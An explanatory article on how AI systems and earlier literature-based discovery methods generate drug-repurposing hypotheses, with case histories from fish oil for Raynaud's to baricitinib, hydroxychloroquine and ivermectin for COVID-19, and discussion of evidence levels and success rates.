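# Vetting medical hypotheses that AI systems draw from published literature

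## How AI systems derive medical hypotheses from published papers

Literature-based discovery is a way of finding scientific hypotheses by combining claims from papers that do not cite each other. One group of papers may establish that a substance changes something in the body, and another group that the same change matters in some disease. If nobody reads both, the link between the substance and the disease can go unstated for years. In medicine, researchers use the method mostly for drug repurposing, which means finding a new use for a drug already approved or tested for another disease. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 30 percent of drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later gain at least one more approved use, and attributes most past repurposing to luck.

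AI systems now search published papers for medical hypotheses on a very large scale. They produce many proposals, which are claims, not yet tested in people, that a drug may treat a disease or that one thing causes another. How much checking a proposal needs, and where, depends a good deal on how the system arrived at it.

### Swanson's ABC model

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued from published articles alone that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes clamp down in the cold. The argument has three terms:

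- A affects B. Articles on fish oil (A) reported that eicosapentaenoic acid, one of its fatty acids, lowers the viscosity, or thickness, of blood (B).
- B affects C. Articles on Raynaud's disease (C) reported abnormally high blood viscosity in patients.
- No paper joined A and C, so Swanson drew the conclusion himself: fish oil might help.

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two such bodies of work complementary, because combining them yields something new, and noninteractive, because neither cites the other and other authors seldom or never cite them together. Since nobody can know what a scientist has privately thought of, they chose citations as the test, which anyone can check in the printed record.

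They also deny that the chain "proves" anything; its purpose is to call attention to an association that may deserve study. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, pointed out that a controlled trial in 32 patients soon reported a benefit. The caution is still necessary, because thick blood in Raynaud's patients may merely accompany their attacks rather than cause them, in which case thinning the blood would not help their fingers.

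Swanson made his first discovery by going through article titles by hand. By 1996 he and Smalheiser had a program, Arrowsmith, that did the clerical work. The user names two topics, and a search of Medline, the main database of biomedical articles, retrieves the titles on each. The program then lists every word found in both sets, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones. A person reads the titles behind each shared word and judges whether a real argument connects them. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) repeated the fish oil case with current tools and found 4,554 distinct terms in the Raynaud's titles, 1,059 in the fish oil titles and only 27 in both, including "blood viscosity".

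A shared term doesn't show the direction of an effect, however. "Blood viscosity" would appear in both sets of titles whether fish oil thinned the blood or thickened it, but that difference determines whether the oil would help or harm. Human readers also confuse the direction. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025), a review of the field, reverses both links of Swanson's chain, pairing Raynaud's disease with low viscosity and fish oil with high. The two errors cancel, so the conclusion still looks sound. Direction was central to a later case of Swanson and Smalheiser's. Earlier studies had suggested that the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect route by which it might worsen patients' cognition.

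Researchers run the ABC model in two modes, which Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019), in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, define. Closed discovery starts from both ends, say fish oil and Raynaud's disease, and looks for B terms that could connect them, so it suits a hypothesis that somebody already holds. Open discovery starts from one end only. It collects the B terms linked to that starting point, then everything linked to those B terms, and returns a list of candidates for the other end. (Accounts differ on which mode Swanson used. *EpiphaNet* describes a path outward from Raynaud's disease through "blood factors" to fish oil, while *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* holds that he did not use open discovery.)

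Open discovery is much harder than closed discovery. If a disease connects to 100 intermediate terms, and each of those to 100 substances, there are 10,000 routes to sort, most of them trivial. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports a 2004 automated open search for Raynaud's disease in which fish oil ranked 1,025th. Magnesium, which Swanson had linked to migraine, ranked 166th on the migraine list. Anyone who vets a single proposal is in effect doing closed discovery, and knowing how long a list the proposal came from changes how they see it.

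### Predicting missing links in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that links drugs, genes, diseases and other entities by stated relations instead of shared words. Each entity is a node, and each recorded relation, such as "this drug acts on this protein", is an edge between two nodes. An ABC chain is a path of two edges. A new hypothesis is an edge that the database lacks but that the surrounding edges make plausible. Computer scientists call the search for such edges link prediction.

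TxGNN, the system that Huang and colleagues built, works on a graph of 123,527 nodes and about 8 million edges. It covers 17,080 diseases and 7,957 approved or experimental drugs, with 9,388 recorded indications (the drug treats the disease) and 30,675 contraindications (the drug is unsafe for people who have it). For 92 percent of the diseases the graph records no treatment at all. TxGNN scores a drug-disease pair as follows:

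1. Every node starts as a list of random numbers, its embedding.
2. Each node takes in information from its neighbors. For every type of relation, the program multiplies the neighbors' lists by a set of weights specific to that relation, averages the results and adds the average to the node's own list. It repeats the step, so that a drug's numbers come to reflect the proteins it acts on and then whatever those proteins connect to.
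3. A poorly studied disease borrows from its relatives. The program counts the genes, symptoms, environmental exposures and neighboring diseases that two diseases share, averages the embeddings of the most similar diseases, and mixes the average into the disease's own embedding. The borrowed part has a weight of 0.7 × e^(−0.7n) + 0.2, where n is the number of relevant links the disease already has. That comes to 0.90 for a disease with no such links, 0.55 for a disease with one, and almost exactly 0.20 for a disease with ten.
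4. The program multiplies three lists position by position (the disease's embedding, the drug's embedding and a list of weights for the relation "treats"), adds up the products to get a sum s, and converts s into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

In an example of the last step with invented numbers, the disease is (1, 0.5, −1), the drug is (2, 1, 0.5) and the weights for "treats" are (1, 2, 1). The products are 2, 1 and −0.5, their sum is 2.5, and the score is 0.92. If the weights for "is unsafe in" are (−1, 1, 1), the same drug and disease give a sum of −2 and a score of 0.12.

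The developers set the weights by training the program on pairs that the graph records as related and counterpart pairs labeled as unrelated, adjusting the weights until the scores separated the two. They trained it first on every kind of relation in the graph, then only on relations between drugs and diseases. A high score therefore means that a drug and disease resemble the treatment pairs that curators have already recorded, but it is not necessarily the probability that the drug works.

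To test whether such scores can identify known treatments, Huang and colleagues hid every known treatment for a random set of diseases. TxGNN recovered the hidden treatments better than the best of eight rival methods, by 19 percent on a standard measure of ranking quality. In another test, they used the records of 1.27 million patients at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York to measure how strongly each drug was associated with each disease. TxGNN's top new candidates had an average log-odds ratio of 2.26, compared with 1.09 for pairs in general and 2.92 for approved uses, so doctors were already prescribing many of these drugs for these diseases. Huang and colleagues did not use the records to check whether the patients got better.

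TxGNN also returns the path of edges that contributed most to a score. For Kleefstra syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that delays speech and development, it ranked zolpidem first, although a sleeping pill seems a poor fit for a child with an underactive brain. The path ran through *GABRG2*, a gene for part of the receptor zolpidem acts on, to autism susceptibility. Huang and colleagues then found anecdotes and a few clinical studies in which zolpidem had briefly roused people with severe brain injuries. A path like this gives a vetter separate links to check, but it can also make a prediction more convincing whether or not it is correct. When 12 clinicians and scientists judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, seeing the paths raised their accuracy by 46 percent and their confidence by 49 percent. However, 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, a far higher share than in any real list of untested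 proposals.

*Artificial intelligence in drug research and development* describes two variations on this approach. The program deepDR merges ten networks of drugs, diseases, targets and side effects, and GDRnet scores drug-disease pairs directly on a four-layer graph that includes anatomy.

### Language-model agents that write and rank hypotheses

A graph can hold only the relation types its builders defined. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can work from the papers as written. Developers turn a language model into an agent by giving it a goal and tools, such as a literature search, and letting it work through many steps without supervision. The hypothesis systems of the past two years divide the work among several agents. Some write proposals, and others criticize and rank them.

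Google's Co-Scientist is the best known of these systems. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes the roles of its agents. A generation agent drafts hypotheses from the literature, a proximity agent groups similar ones, and a reflection agent reviews them for correctness and novelty. A ranking agent then runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs and decides each match by simulated debate. The system scores hypotheses with Elo ratings, as in chess, so a winner gains more points for beating a highly rated opponent. An evolution agent rewrites and combines the top-ranked hypotheses for the next round, and a meta-review agent writes the final report.

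*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published by Gottweis, Weng, Daryin and colleagues in *Nature* on May 19, 2026, describes an AI system that was asked to find existing drugs for acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist proposed new candidates and combinations, and laboratory tests on cells supported some of them. The system also proposed drug targets for liver fibrosis and mechanisms of antibiotic resistance.

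The same issue of *Nature* included a paper on Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Robin combines two literature-search agents, Crow and Falcon, with a third agent, Finch, that analyzes experimental data, so that lab results inform the next round of proposals. Its developers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *Robin* (2025), the earlier preprint, reports that the system proposed helping the cells behind the retina engulf debris and suggested a class of drugs called ROCK inhibitors for this purpose. After a cycle of cell experiments, it chose ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as the strongest of those tested. Others had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, but not for the dry form by this mechanism. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) summarizes a follow-up experiment that implicated the gene *ABCA1*.

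Neither system has produced a result in patients. Both teams say their candidates still need preclinical and clinical testing, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Clinical Laboratory International reports that, in their papers, both teams also ask for better access to negative and unpublished results. Journals mostly publish experiments that worked, so a system limited to published papers has few failed ones to draw on.

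In both tournaments a language model picks the winners, so a high rank reflects the model's preferences, not experimental results. *HypoEvolve* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much such ranking adds. Its system starts with six proposals for treating a given cancer and generates six more, some by merging the arguments of two proposals and others by swapping the drug or questioning an assumption. A language model compares all twelve in pairs, and the system keeps the best six. After three rounds, it returns its top hypothesis, which always uses a drug from a fixed list of 61.

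Liu and colleagues ran this for 34 types of cancer and scored the winners against two databases that the agents had not used for ranking. One of them, DepMap, records how badly cancer cells need each gene to survive. The winning drugs scored 0.171 there, on a scale that credits a drug only if its target matters more in that cancer than in cancers generally, against 0.039 for a single request to the same language model. That is a real gain. But the agents' own ratings of their hypotheses rose in every one of 94 runs, from an average of 50 to 112, while the match between drug and cancer in the other database, Open Targets, peaked in the second generation and then slipped. And an imitation of Co-Scientist's design, built on the same small model, scored about the same as the single request although it used 288 calls to the model per run. (The imitation is not Google's system, which uses far more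 computing power.)

The measure also favors old knowledge. Two of its highest scores go to imatinib for chronic myelogenous leukemia and vemurafenib for melanoma, which have both been standard treatments for years. Liu and colleagues ran no new experiments, and they acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's prior exposure to the answers.

These tools are moving from papers into ordinary laboratories. Google has begun to offer Co-Scientist to individual researchers under the name Hypothesis Generation. *OpenScientist* describes an open system that takes a question and, optionally, the user's own data, then alternates between analysis and literature for ten rounds by default. AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026) reports on Biomni, another research agent for laboratories. WTOP News' *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic announced Claude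 Science, a tool for drug development, and plans to run its own drug programs for overlooked diseases.

### MATRIX: every drug against every disease

Most of these systems start from a disease that somebody has chosen. MATRIX, a platform run by the American nonprofit Every Cure, instead scores pairings of about 4,000 approved drugs with about 18,000 diseases, and can produce tens of millions of predictions in less than a day. Every Cure's co-founder, David Fajgenbaum, is a physician who recovered from Castleman disease, an immune disorder, after trying the transplant drug sirolimus on himself.

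People then review the ranked pairs. Every Cure's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) gives the count at each stage: 75 million possible pairs, about 8,000 assessed, 99 medical reviews, 16 deeper reviews, 11 endorsements from a council of outside scientists, and 9 active programs. The medical team looks at more than 1,000 opportunities a month and feeds its verdicts back into the ranking. It has looked at only roughly one pair in 9,400, so the ranking alone has set aside nearly all the others. Some of the nine programs began as suggestions from experts, not from the algorithm, so it is hard to attribute any particular success rate to MATRIX.

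ARPA-H, the US government's agency for high-risk health research, partly funds the project through a contract it awarded to Every Cure in early 2024. ARPA-H's *MATRIX* divides the project into two phases. Phase 1 builds and publishes the scores, giving a "probability of efficacy" for each pair. Phase 2 is to take at least 30 of the best candidates into preclinical and clinical validation. That would more than triple the current number of programs and should produce a batch of machine-ranked proposals with known outcomes, which the field badly lacks.

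### Off-label use and the ladder of evidence

Unlike a new drug, a repurposed drug is already in pharmacies. In the United States, any licensed doctor may prescribe an approved drug off-label, which means for a disease or patient group, or at a dose, that its official label does not cover.

In 2016, for example, Fajgenbaum's uncle had angiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, and standard treatments had failed. Fajgenbaum found a little-noticed 2013 paper that reported high levels of a protein, PD-L1, in several patients with this cancer. Pembrolizumab, a drug approved for other cancers, acts on the same pathway. This is Swanson's reasoning, but the doctors made it much stronger by testing the uncle's own tumor for PD-L1 before they gave him the drug. Every Cure's annual report says he was still free of cancer nine years later, though such reports tend to feature patients who did well.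 American cancer guidelines now list pembrolizumab for angiosarcoma, although this use is still off label.

One recovery is evidence, but of a weak kind. Medical researchers commonly rank studies by how many other explanations the design rules out:

| Type of study | What investigators do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cell study | Apply the drug to cells in a dish | Whether a safe dose reaches the right tissue, and whether the effect matters in a living body |
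| Animal study | Treat animals that have a similar disease | Whether people respond as the animals do |
| Case report | Describe one or a few treated patients | Whether they would have recovered anyway |
| Observational study | Compare people who took the drug with people who did not | Whether the groups differed in some other way that explains the result |
| Randomized trial | Assign the treatment by chance, so that the groups differ only in treatment and luck | Whether luck explains the result, especially in a small trial |

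Co-Scientist's leukemia drugs and Robin's ripasudil have reached only the lowest level of testing. HypoEvolve's proposals have not reached it, because a match with a database is not a test of the drug. Fish oil for Raynaud's disease reached the highest level. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to twelve fish oil capsules a day or an olive oil placebo. With so few patients, chance remains a serious alternative explanation for the result.

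### Who acts on a proposal

The same proposal can reach a researcher, a clinician or a patient, and a mistake has different consequences for each. Suppose one in twenty proposals of a certain kind is right. A researcher who tests twenty of them in cells loses some months and money on the nineteen that are wrong, but may find that the one correct proposal justifies the effort. For the researcher, vetting mainly means deciding which candidates to test first and which to drop because somebody has already tried them.

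A clinician who acts on the same twenty proposals gives nineteen patients a drug that does not help and may cause side effects. Clinical use therefore requires stronger evidence, including evidence on matters that a ranking leaves out, such as the dose, the patient's other medicines and the treatments that the new one would displace. Huang and colleagues likewise say that TxGNN's candidates would need extensive screening for safety, efficacy, dosage and timing. Google DeepMind states in a note attached to Co-Scientist that users are responsible for any decision they base on its output.

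Patients have the most at stake in these hypotheses and the least ability to check them. They can look up TxGNN's predictions on a public website, and ARPA-H intends MATRIX's scores to be open as well. A patient who finds a drug there can take the prediction to a doctor or, if it is something like fish oil or magnesium, buy it the same day. Some patients, like Fajgenbaum's uncle, will have no other treatment left and may reasonably accept a low chance of success. Others have a treatment that works and could be tempted to drop it. A rank or score is close to useless to either group without a plain statement of what kind of study, if any, supports the prediction.

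## What happened when earlier proposals were tested

Randomized trials have tested only a few of the hypotheses that people or programs have drawn from published papers. The six cases below are documented well enough to follow from proposal to result, and in three of them the treatment seems to have helped at least some patients. Two of the failures, hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin for COVID-19, were proposed by people who had read laboratory papers, without the help of a discovery program. But the proposals rested on the kinds of paper that AI systems now search, and very large numbers of people took the drugs before the main trials had results.

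### Fish oil and magnesium

The 1989 trial of fish oil for Raynaud's disease measured blood flow in the patients' fingers at room temperature and in water as cold as 10°C, and timed how long the flow took to stop. In the fish oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without another disease, improved. Among them, the investigators could no longer trigger an attack in 5 of 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil.

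*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* gives a p-value of 0.05 for the comparison of 5 in 11 with 1 in 9. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment does nothing. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for such small groups, gives about 0.16 for the same numbers. But other measurements were also better with fish oil. In the coldest water, for example, finger blood pressure was 32 mm Hg higher.

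The trial did not test part of Swanson's argument, which was that fish oil would help patients with Raynaud's through its effect on blood viscosity. The investigators expected it to help because omega-3 fatty acids improve the response of blood vessels to a poor blood supply, and they reported results for flow and pressure. Fish oil could help these patients even if viscosity has little to do with it. Fish oil needs no prescription, and nobody seems to have counted how many patients took it because of the hypothesis.

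Magnesium for migraine has a more mixed record. Swanson found eleven indirect connections between the two in published articles, which he reported in *Migraine and Magnesium* (1988). In 1996 two German research groups published randomized trials of magnesium for preventing attacks. Peikert and colleagues gave 81 patients 600 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo. By the last four weeks of a twelve-week course, attacks had fallen by 42 percent with magnesium and 16 percent with placebo. Pfaffenrath and colleagues tested a somewhat lower dose of a different magnesium salt in 69 patients and stopped early because 10 of 35 patients had responded to magnesium and 10 of 34 to placebo. The trials may have disagreed because of the dose, the salt or chance. In 2012 the American Academy of Neurology rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine, a fair description of such evidence.

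Secondary accounts of the field often overstate these results, so a count of successes based on them will be too high. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, an essay on the history of literature-based discovery, says that later clinical trials validated Swanson's ideas about fish oil, magnesium and irregular heartbeat in endurance athletes. But neither the magnesium paper nor the athlete paper it cites is a trial of a treatment. The first measured magnesium in the blood and saliva of young migraine patients, and the second discusses endurance sport as a risk factor.

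### Baricitinib for COVID-19

Baricitinib is the best example of a machine-assisted proposal that large trials later supported. On February 4, 2020, about five weeks after China reported the first cluster of cases, *The Lancet* published a letter by Richardson and colleagues, *Baricitinib as potential treatment for 2019-nCoV acute respiratory disease*. Most of them worked at BenevolentAI, a London company that built its large knowledge graph partly with software that extracts relations from papers.

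Richardson and colleagues reasoned that the virus probably gets into lung cells by endocytosis, in which a cell folds its outer membrane around a particle and pulls it inside. A protein called AAK1 helps to regulate that process, so a drug that blocks AAK1 might keep the virus out. Of the 378 AAK1-blocking compounds in the graph, 47 were approved medicines, and six of those bound the protein tightly. Several of the six were cancer drugs that would have needed dangerously high doses. Baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, reaches a high enough level in the blood at its ordinary dose. It also reduces inflammation by blocking enzymes called Janus kinases, so they suggested a trial to see whether it could reduce both viral entry and inflammation.

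Few patients took baricitinib for COVID-19 outside studies before trial results were available. Doctors in Italy treated small groups in spring 2020, and three large randomized trials followed. ACTT-2, run by the US National Institutes of Health, added baricitinib or a placebo to the antiviral drug remdesivir. COV-BARRIER, sponsored by baricitinib's manufacturer, Eli Lilly, added the drug to standard care. RECOVERY, a British trial that tested many COVID-19 treatments in hospital patients, compared usual care with and without baricitinib.

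| Trial | Patients | Main result | Deaths within 28 days, with and without baricitinib |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 (2020) | 1,033 | Median recovery in 7 days, against 8 | 5.1% and 7.8% |
| COV-BARRIER (2021) | 1,525 | Worsening or death in 27.8%, against 30.5% | 8% and 13% |
| RECOVERY (2022) | 8,156 | Deaths, as in the next column | 12% and 14% |

Each of the two earlier trials left room for doubt on its own. The difference in deaths in ACTT-2 could have been due to chance. COV-BARRIER did not meet its primary endpoint, and its striking result on deaths was a secondary one. RECOVERY was large enough to detect a modest effect, and most of its patients were already taking steroids, which also reduce inflammation. In that trial, 514 of 4,148 patients given baricitinib died, compared with 546 of 4,008 given usual care alone, or about one fewer death for every 80 patients treated. The FDA authorized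 baricitinib for emergency use in November 2020, after ACTT-2, and fully approved it in May 2022.

The graph led to the right drug, but it is much less clear that the drug worked for the reason it was chosen. Tofacitinib, another arthritis drug that blocks Janus kinases, has no detectable effect on AAK1, yet it also reduced the combined rate of death and respiratory failure in a Brazilian trial of 289 patients. Most of baricitinib's benefit therefore probably comes from reducing inflammation, which doctors already knew it did, and the effect on AAK1 that led to its selection probably contributed little. Richardson and colleagues had named both effects, so they deserve credit for the prediction, but a good result in patients does not show that every step in the reasoning behind it was correct.

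### Estrogen and Alzheimer's disease

In the estrogen case, the hypothesis came from observational studies, not the discovery program. By 1996 several of these studies had suggested that women who took estrogen after menopause were less likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. In *Linking Estrogen to Alzheimers-Disease*, Smalheiser and Swanson (1996) used Arrowsmith to look for a mechanism. They searched for substances and processes that estrogen was known to affect and that other researchers had separately studied in Alzheimer's disease.

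What looked like strong support came the following year, when Johns Hopkins' *Estrogen Use May Reduce Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (1997) reported that women on estrogen in a long-running study had a 54 percent lower relative risk of Alzheimer's. Claudia Kawas, the neurologist who presented the finding, expected a large effect on public health if clinical research confirmed the finding, since only 12 to 15 percent of eligible American women were taking estrogen.

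Many more women were soon taking hormones. Hersh, Stefanick and Stafford (2004), in *National Use of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy*, estimated that annual prescriptions in the United States rose from 58 million in 1995 to 90 million in 1999, enough for about 15 million women. Most presumably took hormones for hot flashes or hoping to protect their bones or hearts. We don't know how many hoped to prevent dementia.

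The Women's Health Initiative Memory Study then tested the idea by randomly assigning 4,532 women aged 65 or older, none of whom had dementia, to take either a placebo or estrogen combined with a second hormone, a progestin. *Estrogen plus progestin and the incidence of dementia and mild cognitive impairment* (2003) reports that after about four years, 40 of the 2,229 women on hormones had developed probable dementia, compared with 21 of the 2,303 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 2.05, meaning that cases arose at about twice the rate in the hormone group. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 61 cases, and the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 1.21 to 3.48. Even the lowest value in that range is an increase in risk, whereas the observational study had found the risk cut by more than half.

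A parallel trial gave estrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy, so its results bear on whether the progestin was to blame. In 2004 Shumaker, Legault and colleagues, in *Conjugated equine estrogens and incidence of probable dementia and mild cognitive impairment*, reported 28 cases of dementia with estrogen and 19 with placebo among 2,947 women. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that estrogen protects against dementia. When they pooled the two trials, the hazard ratio was 1.76 (confidence interval 1.19 to 2.60). Some of the women might already have been in the early stages of dementia when they enrolled, so the researchers repeated the analysis without those who had scored low on the first memory test, and the pooled ratio rose to 2.19.

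Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably object that the trials enrolled women of 65 and over, while women usually start hormones around menopause, when the brain might respond differently. *Menopause hormone therapy and risk of mild cognitive impairment or dementia* (2025) pooled one randomized trial and nine observational studies, with just over a million participants. It found no significant association between hormones and dementia, even when the women were grouped by the age at which they started. The certainty of this evidence ranged from moderate to very low. Medical Dialogues' *Menopause Hormone Therapy Shows No Association with Dementia Risk* reports that the FDA has recently dropped the boxed warning about dementia from hormone labels. So the doubled risk may not apply to younger women, but nearly thirty years of research have not confirmed the protection that Smalheiser and Swanson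 set out to explain.

The search could not have shown whether estrogen protected the brain, harmed it or did nothing. Estrogen affects many processes in the body, and researchers have studied many processes in Alzheimer's disease, so the two lists were bound to overlap in any case. The mechanisms the search found made the observational finding look better supported but did not test it. That finding was vulnerable to confounding, because women who chose hormones tended to be healthier and better educated than women who did not.

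### Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19

Hydroxychloroquine is an old malaria drug that also treats lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Virologists had known since 2005 that its close relative chloroquine could stop the first SARS virus from infecting cells in a dish. In *Remdesivir and chloroquine effectively inhibit the recently emerged novel coronavirus in vitro* (February 2020), Wang and colleagues reported the same for the virus that causes COVID-19. Anyone who read both findings could hypothesize that hydroxychloroquine might treat the disease.

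A French study then seemed to show that the drug worked in patients. In March 2020, *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19*, by Gautret and colleagues, reported that after six days the virus was undetectable in 14 of 20 treated patients (70 percent) but in only 2 of 16 untreated ones. The researchers had not assigned the treatment at random. They had also left six of the original 26 treated patients out of the analysis, including three who had gone to intensive care and one who had died. If all six count as failures, the success rate falls to 54 percent. The comparison group had no such losses. The journal retracted the paper in December 2024.

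Doctors and regulators acted before trials were complete. On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorized emergency use of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine for hospital patients who could not join a trial. Doctors in specialties that rarely used these drugs wrote 1,143 new prescriptions for them in February 2020 and 75,569 in March, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some patients with lupus had trouble getting their usual supply.

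The RECOVERY trial randomly assigned 1,561 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care. Within 28 days, 27.0 percent of the hydroxychloroquine group and 25.0 percent of the usual-care group died. The small excess could be due to chance, but the confidence interval for the rate ratio ran from 0.97 to 1.23, which nearly ruled out a worthwhile reduction in deaths. The investigators announced the result on June 5, and ten days later the FDA revoked its authorization of the drug, citing the lack of benefit and the risk of dangerous heart rhythms.

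Later laboratory work suggests why the cell studies misled people. Chloroquine did block infection in the early experiments, but they used Vero cells, a line from the kidney of an African green monkey. The virus enters these cells through small internal compartments, and chloroquine stops it by making them less acidic. In human airway cells, an enzyme on the cell surface gives the virus another way in. *Chloroquine does not inhibit infection of human lung cells with SARS-CoV-2* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test in a human lung cell line, where the drug had almost no effect.

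### Ivermectin for COVID-19

Ivermectin kills parasitic worms and has an excellent safety record at its usual dose. In April 2020, Caly and colleagues reported in *The FDA-approved drug ivermectin inhibits the replication of SARS-CoV-2 in vitro* that a single treatment cut viral genetic material in Vero cells about 5,000-fold within two days.

A short calculation would have reduced the excitement. The experiment used ivermectin at a concentration of 5 micromolar. According to the drug's US label, a 12 mg dose produces a peak of about 47 nanograms per milliliter of blood. A mole of ivermectin weighs about 875 grams, so that peak is roughly 0.05 micromolar, or one hundredth of the concentration in the experiment. *The Approved Dose of Ivermectin Alone Is Not the Ideal Dose for the Treatment of COVID-19* (Schmith et al., 2020) reports a more detailed analysis, which found that even ten times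 the approved dose would not raise blood levels to the concentration at which the drug halved viral replication.

Small trials nonetheless began to report large benefits from ivermectin. One of the most influential, an Egyptian preprint by Elgazzar and colleagues, reported about 90 percent fewer deaths. Hill and colleagues pooled it with other trials in a meta-analysis and found 56 percent fewer deaths with ivermectin. In July 2021 Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, reported that the Egyptian data contained apparently duplicated patients and some who had died before the study began. The preprint server withdrew the paper. When Hill and colleagues then reanalyzed the trials without those that had a high risk of bias or possible fraud, the survival benefit disappeared.

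The correction did little to curb demand. The CDC reported that American pharmacies filled more than 88,000 ivermectin prescriptions in the week ending August 13, 2021, a month after the withdrawal, compared with a weekly average of about 3,600 before the pandemic. Poison centers also received more calls, some about people who had swallowed products meant for livestock.

Two large placebo-controlled trials of ivermectin reported results in 2022. TOGETHER, in Brazil, gave 1,358 outpatients ivermectin or a placebo for three days. In the ivermectin group, 14.7 percent were hospitalized or spent more than six hours in an emergency unit, compared with 16.3 percent of the placebo group, a difference well within the range of chance. ACTIV-6, in the United States, found a median recovery time of 12 days with ivermectin and 13 with placebo among 1,591 outpatients, a difference that could easily be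 due to chance. It then tested a higher dose for six days, and the median recovery time was 11 days in both groups.

### Hindsight and the choice of examples

These cases are a poor guide to how often such proposals succeed, because they aren't a random sample. The fish oil and magnesium proposals became famous partly because trials seemed to support them, and developers of later systems have used them as standard tests ever since. Even a program that got 990 of 1,000 proposals wrong would produce ten successes that people could cite.

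Swanson also started from conditions he knew first-hand. According to *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, he had Raynaud's, often suffered from migraines, and was a keen runner with chronic atrial fibrillation, the irregular heartbeat he later linked to endurance sport. He therefore came to the literature knowing a good deal about which connections were worth following. The essay concludes that his method is better understood as a way to gather support for a hunch than as an objective procedure for finding one.

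In *Literature-Related Discovery*, Kostoff, Block and colleagues (2007) raised a different objection, that the fish oil hypothesis was hardly new. By the early 1980s many papers had proposed fish oil for circulatory disorders. One from 1984 was titled "Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease", and doctors commonly class Raynaud's as a peripheral vascular disease. None of the papers named Raynaud's, so a search for that word would miss them. Kostoff and colleagues thought the gap came more from poor indexing and narrow searches than from ignorance among doctors.

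Kostoff and colleagues also doubted the replications. In 1996 Gordon and Lindsay tried to reproduce the fish oil finding with a more automated method, which counted words and phrases in article abstracts. Blood viscosity ranked high, but not first, among the intermediate topics they found, and Kostoff and colleagues saw no reason to choose it over the others except that Gordon and Lindsay already knew where it led. Even with that choice made, the search produced many candidate treatments besides fish oil. Kostoff and colleagues had a stake in the argument because they were promoting newer methods of discovery, including their own. But the long candidate lists that other automated searches produced for Raynaud's and migraine support them on this point.

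Swanson answered part of this in his fullest statement of his position, an introductory chapter in Bruza and Weeber's *Literature-based Discovery* (2008). He judged novelty by the printed record alone, and by that standard a paper on peripheral vascular disease does not anticipate a hypothesis about Raynaud's, though it comes close. He also never claimed that a computer could do the work alone. He wrote that recognizing that two papers belong together takes scientific knowledge and inventiveness, and that software should help people find promising pairs to think about.

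This is a good defense of Swanson's work, because whether fish oil helps patients with Raynaud's doesn't depend on why he looked into it. It is a much weaker defense of using his record to predict how a program will perform. The successes came from a well-informed person who picked a few questions carefully, and a system that scores millions of pairs does not have that advantage.

The same chapter describes a hypothesis that seems to have prompted little further research. In 1981 the physiologist Gardner-Medwin linked the supporting cells of the brain to migraine through potassium and a wave of suppressed brain activity called spreading depression. Other scientists cited the paper about 100 times, but when Swanson searched Medline in 2007, he found only six articles on both those cells and migraine. Hypotheses that nobody follows up count as neither successes nor failures, and they probably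 far outnumber either group.

### Overall success rates

No one has published a reliable success rate for medical hypotheses drawn from the literature. In 2007 Kostoff and colleagues pointed out that a fair estimate would require testing a system's whole output, which takes many years. They added that nobody knows how many true discoveries a given search has missed. They knew of no major benefit from open discovery after two decades of work. Baricitinib has since been one clear success for the wider field, but we can't calculate a success rate from it because the number of attempts is unknown.

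Figures for repurposed drugs in general are easier to find but hard to reconcile. Technology Networks' *Drug Repurposing Strategies, Challenges and Successes* quotes a failure rate of 25 to 70 percent for repurposing, against 90 to 95 percent for new drugs. It also reports that more than 100 repurposed drugs entered COVID-19 trials in 2020 and 2021, and that four of them won FDA approval or emergency authorization, a success rate of less than 4 percent. American medical bodies recommended another 15 for off-label use, which raises the rate to at most 19 percent. That figure may still be too high, because an emergency authorization does not show that a drug works. Hydroxychloroquine, for example, had one for eleven weeks before the FDA revoked it.

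The two sets of numbers probably differ because the counting starts at different points. Many repurposing projects begin with a drug doctors have already seen working in patients, and companies tend to pay for trials only when the prospects look good. During the pandemic, researchers rushed drugs into trials on much weaker evidence, often little more than a cell study. An untested proposal from an AI system is more like the pandemic drugs, and most such proposals never reach a trial.

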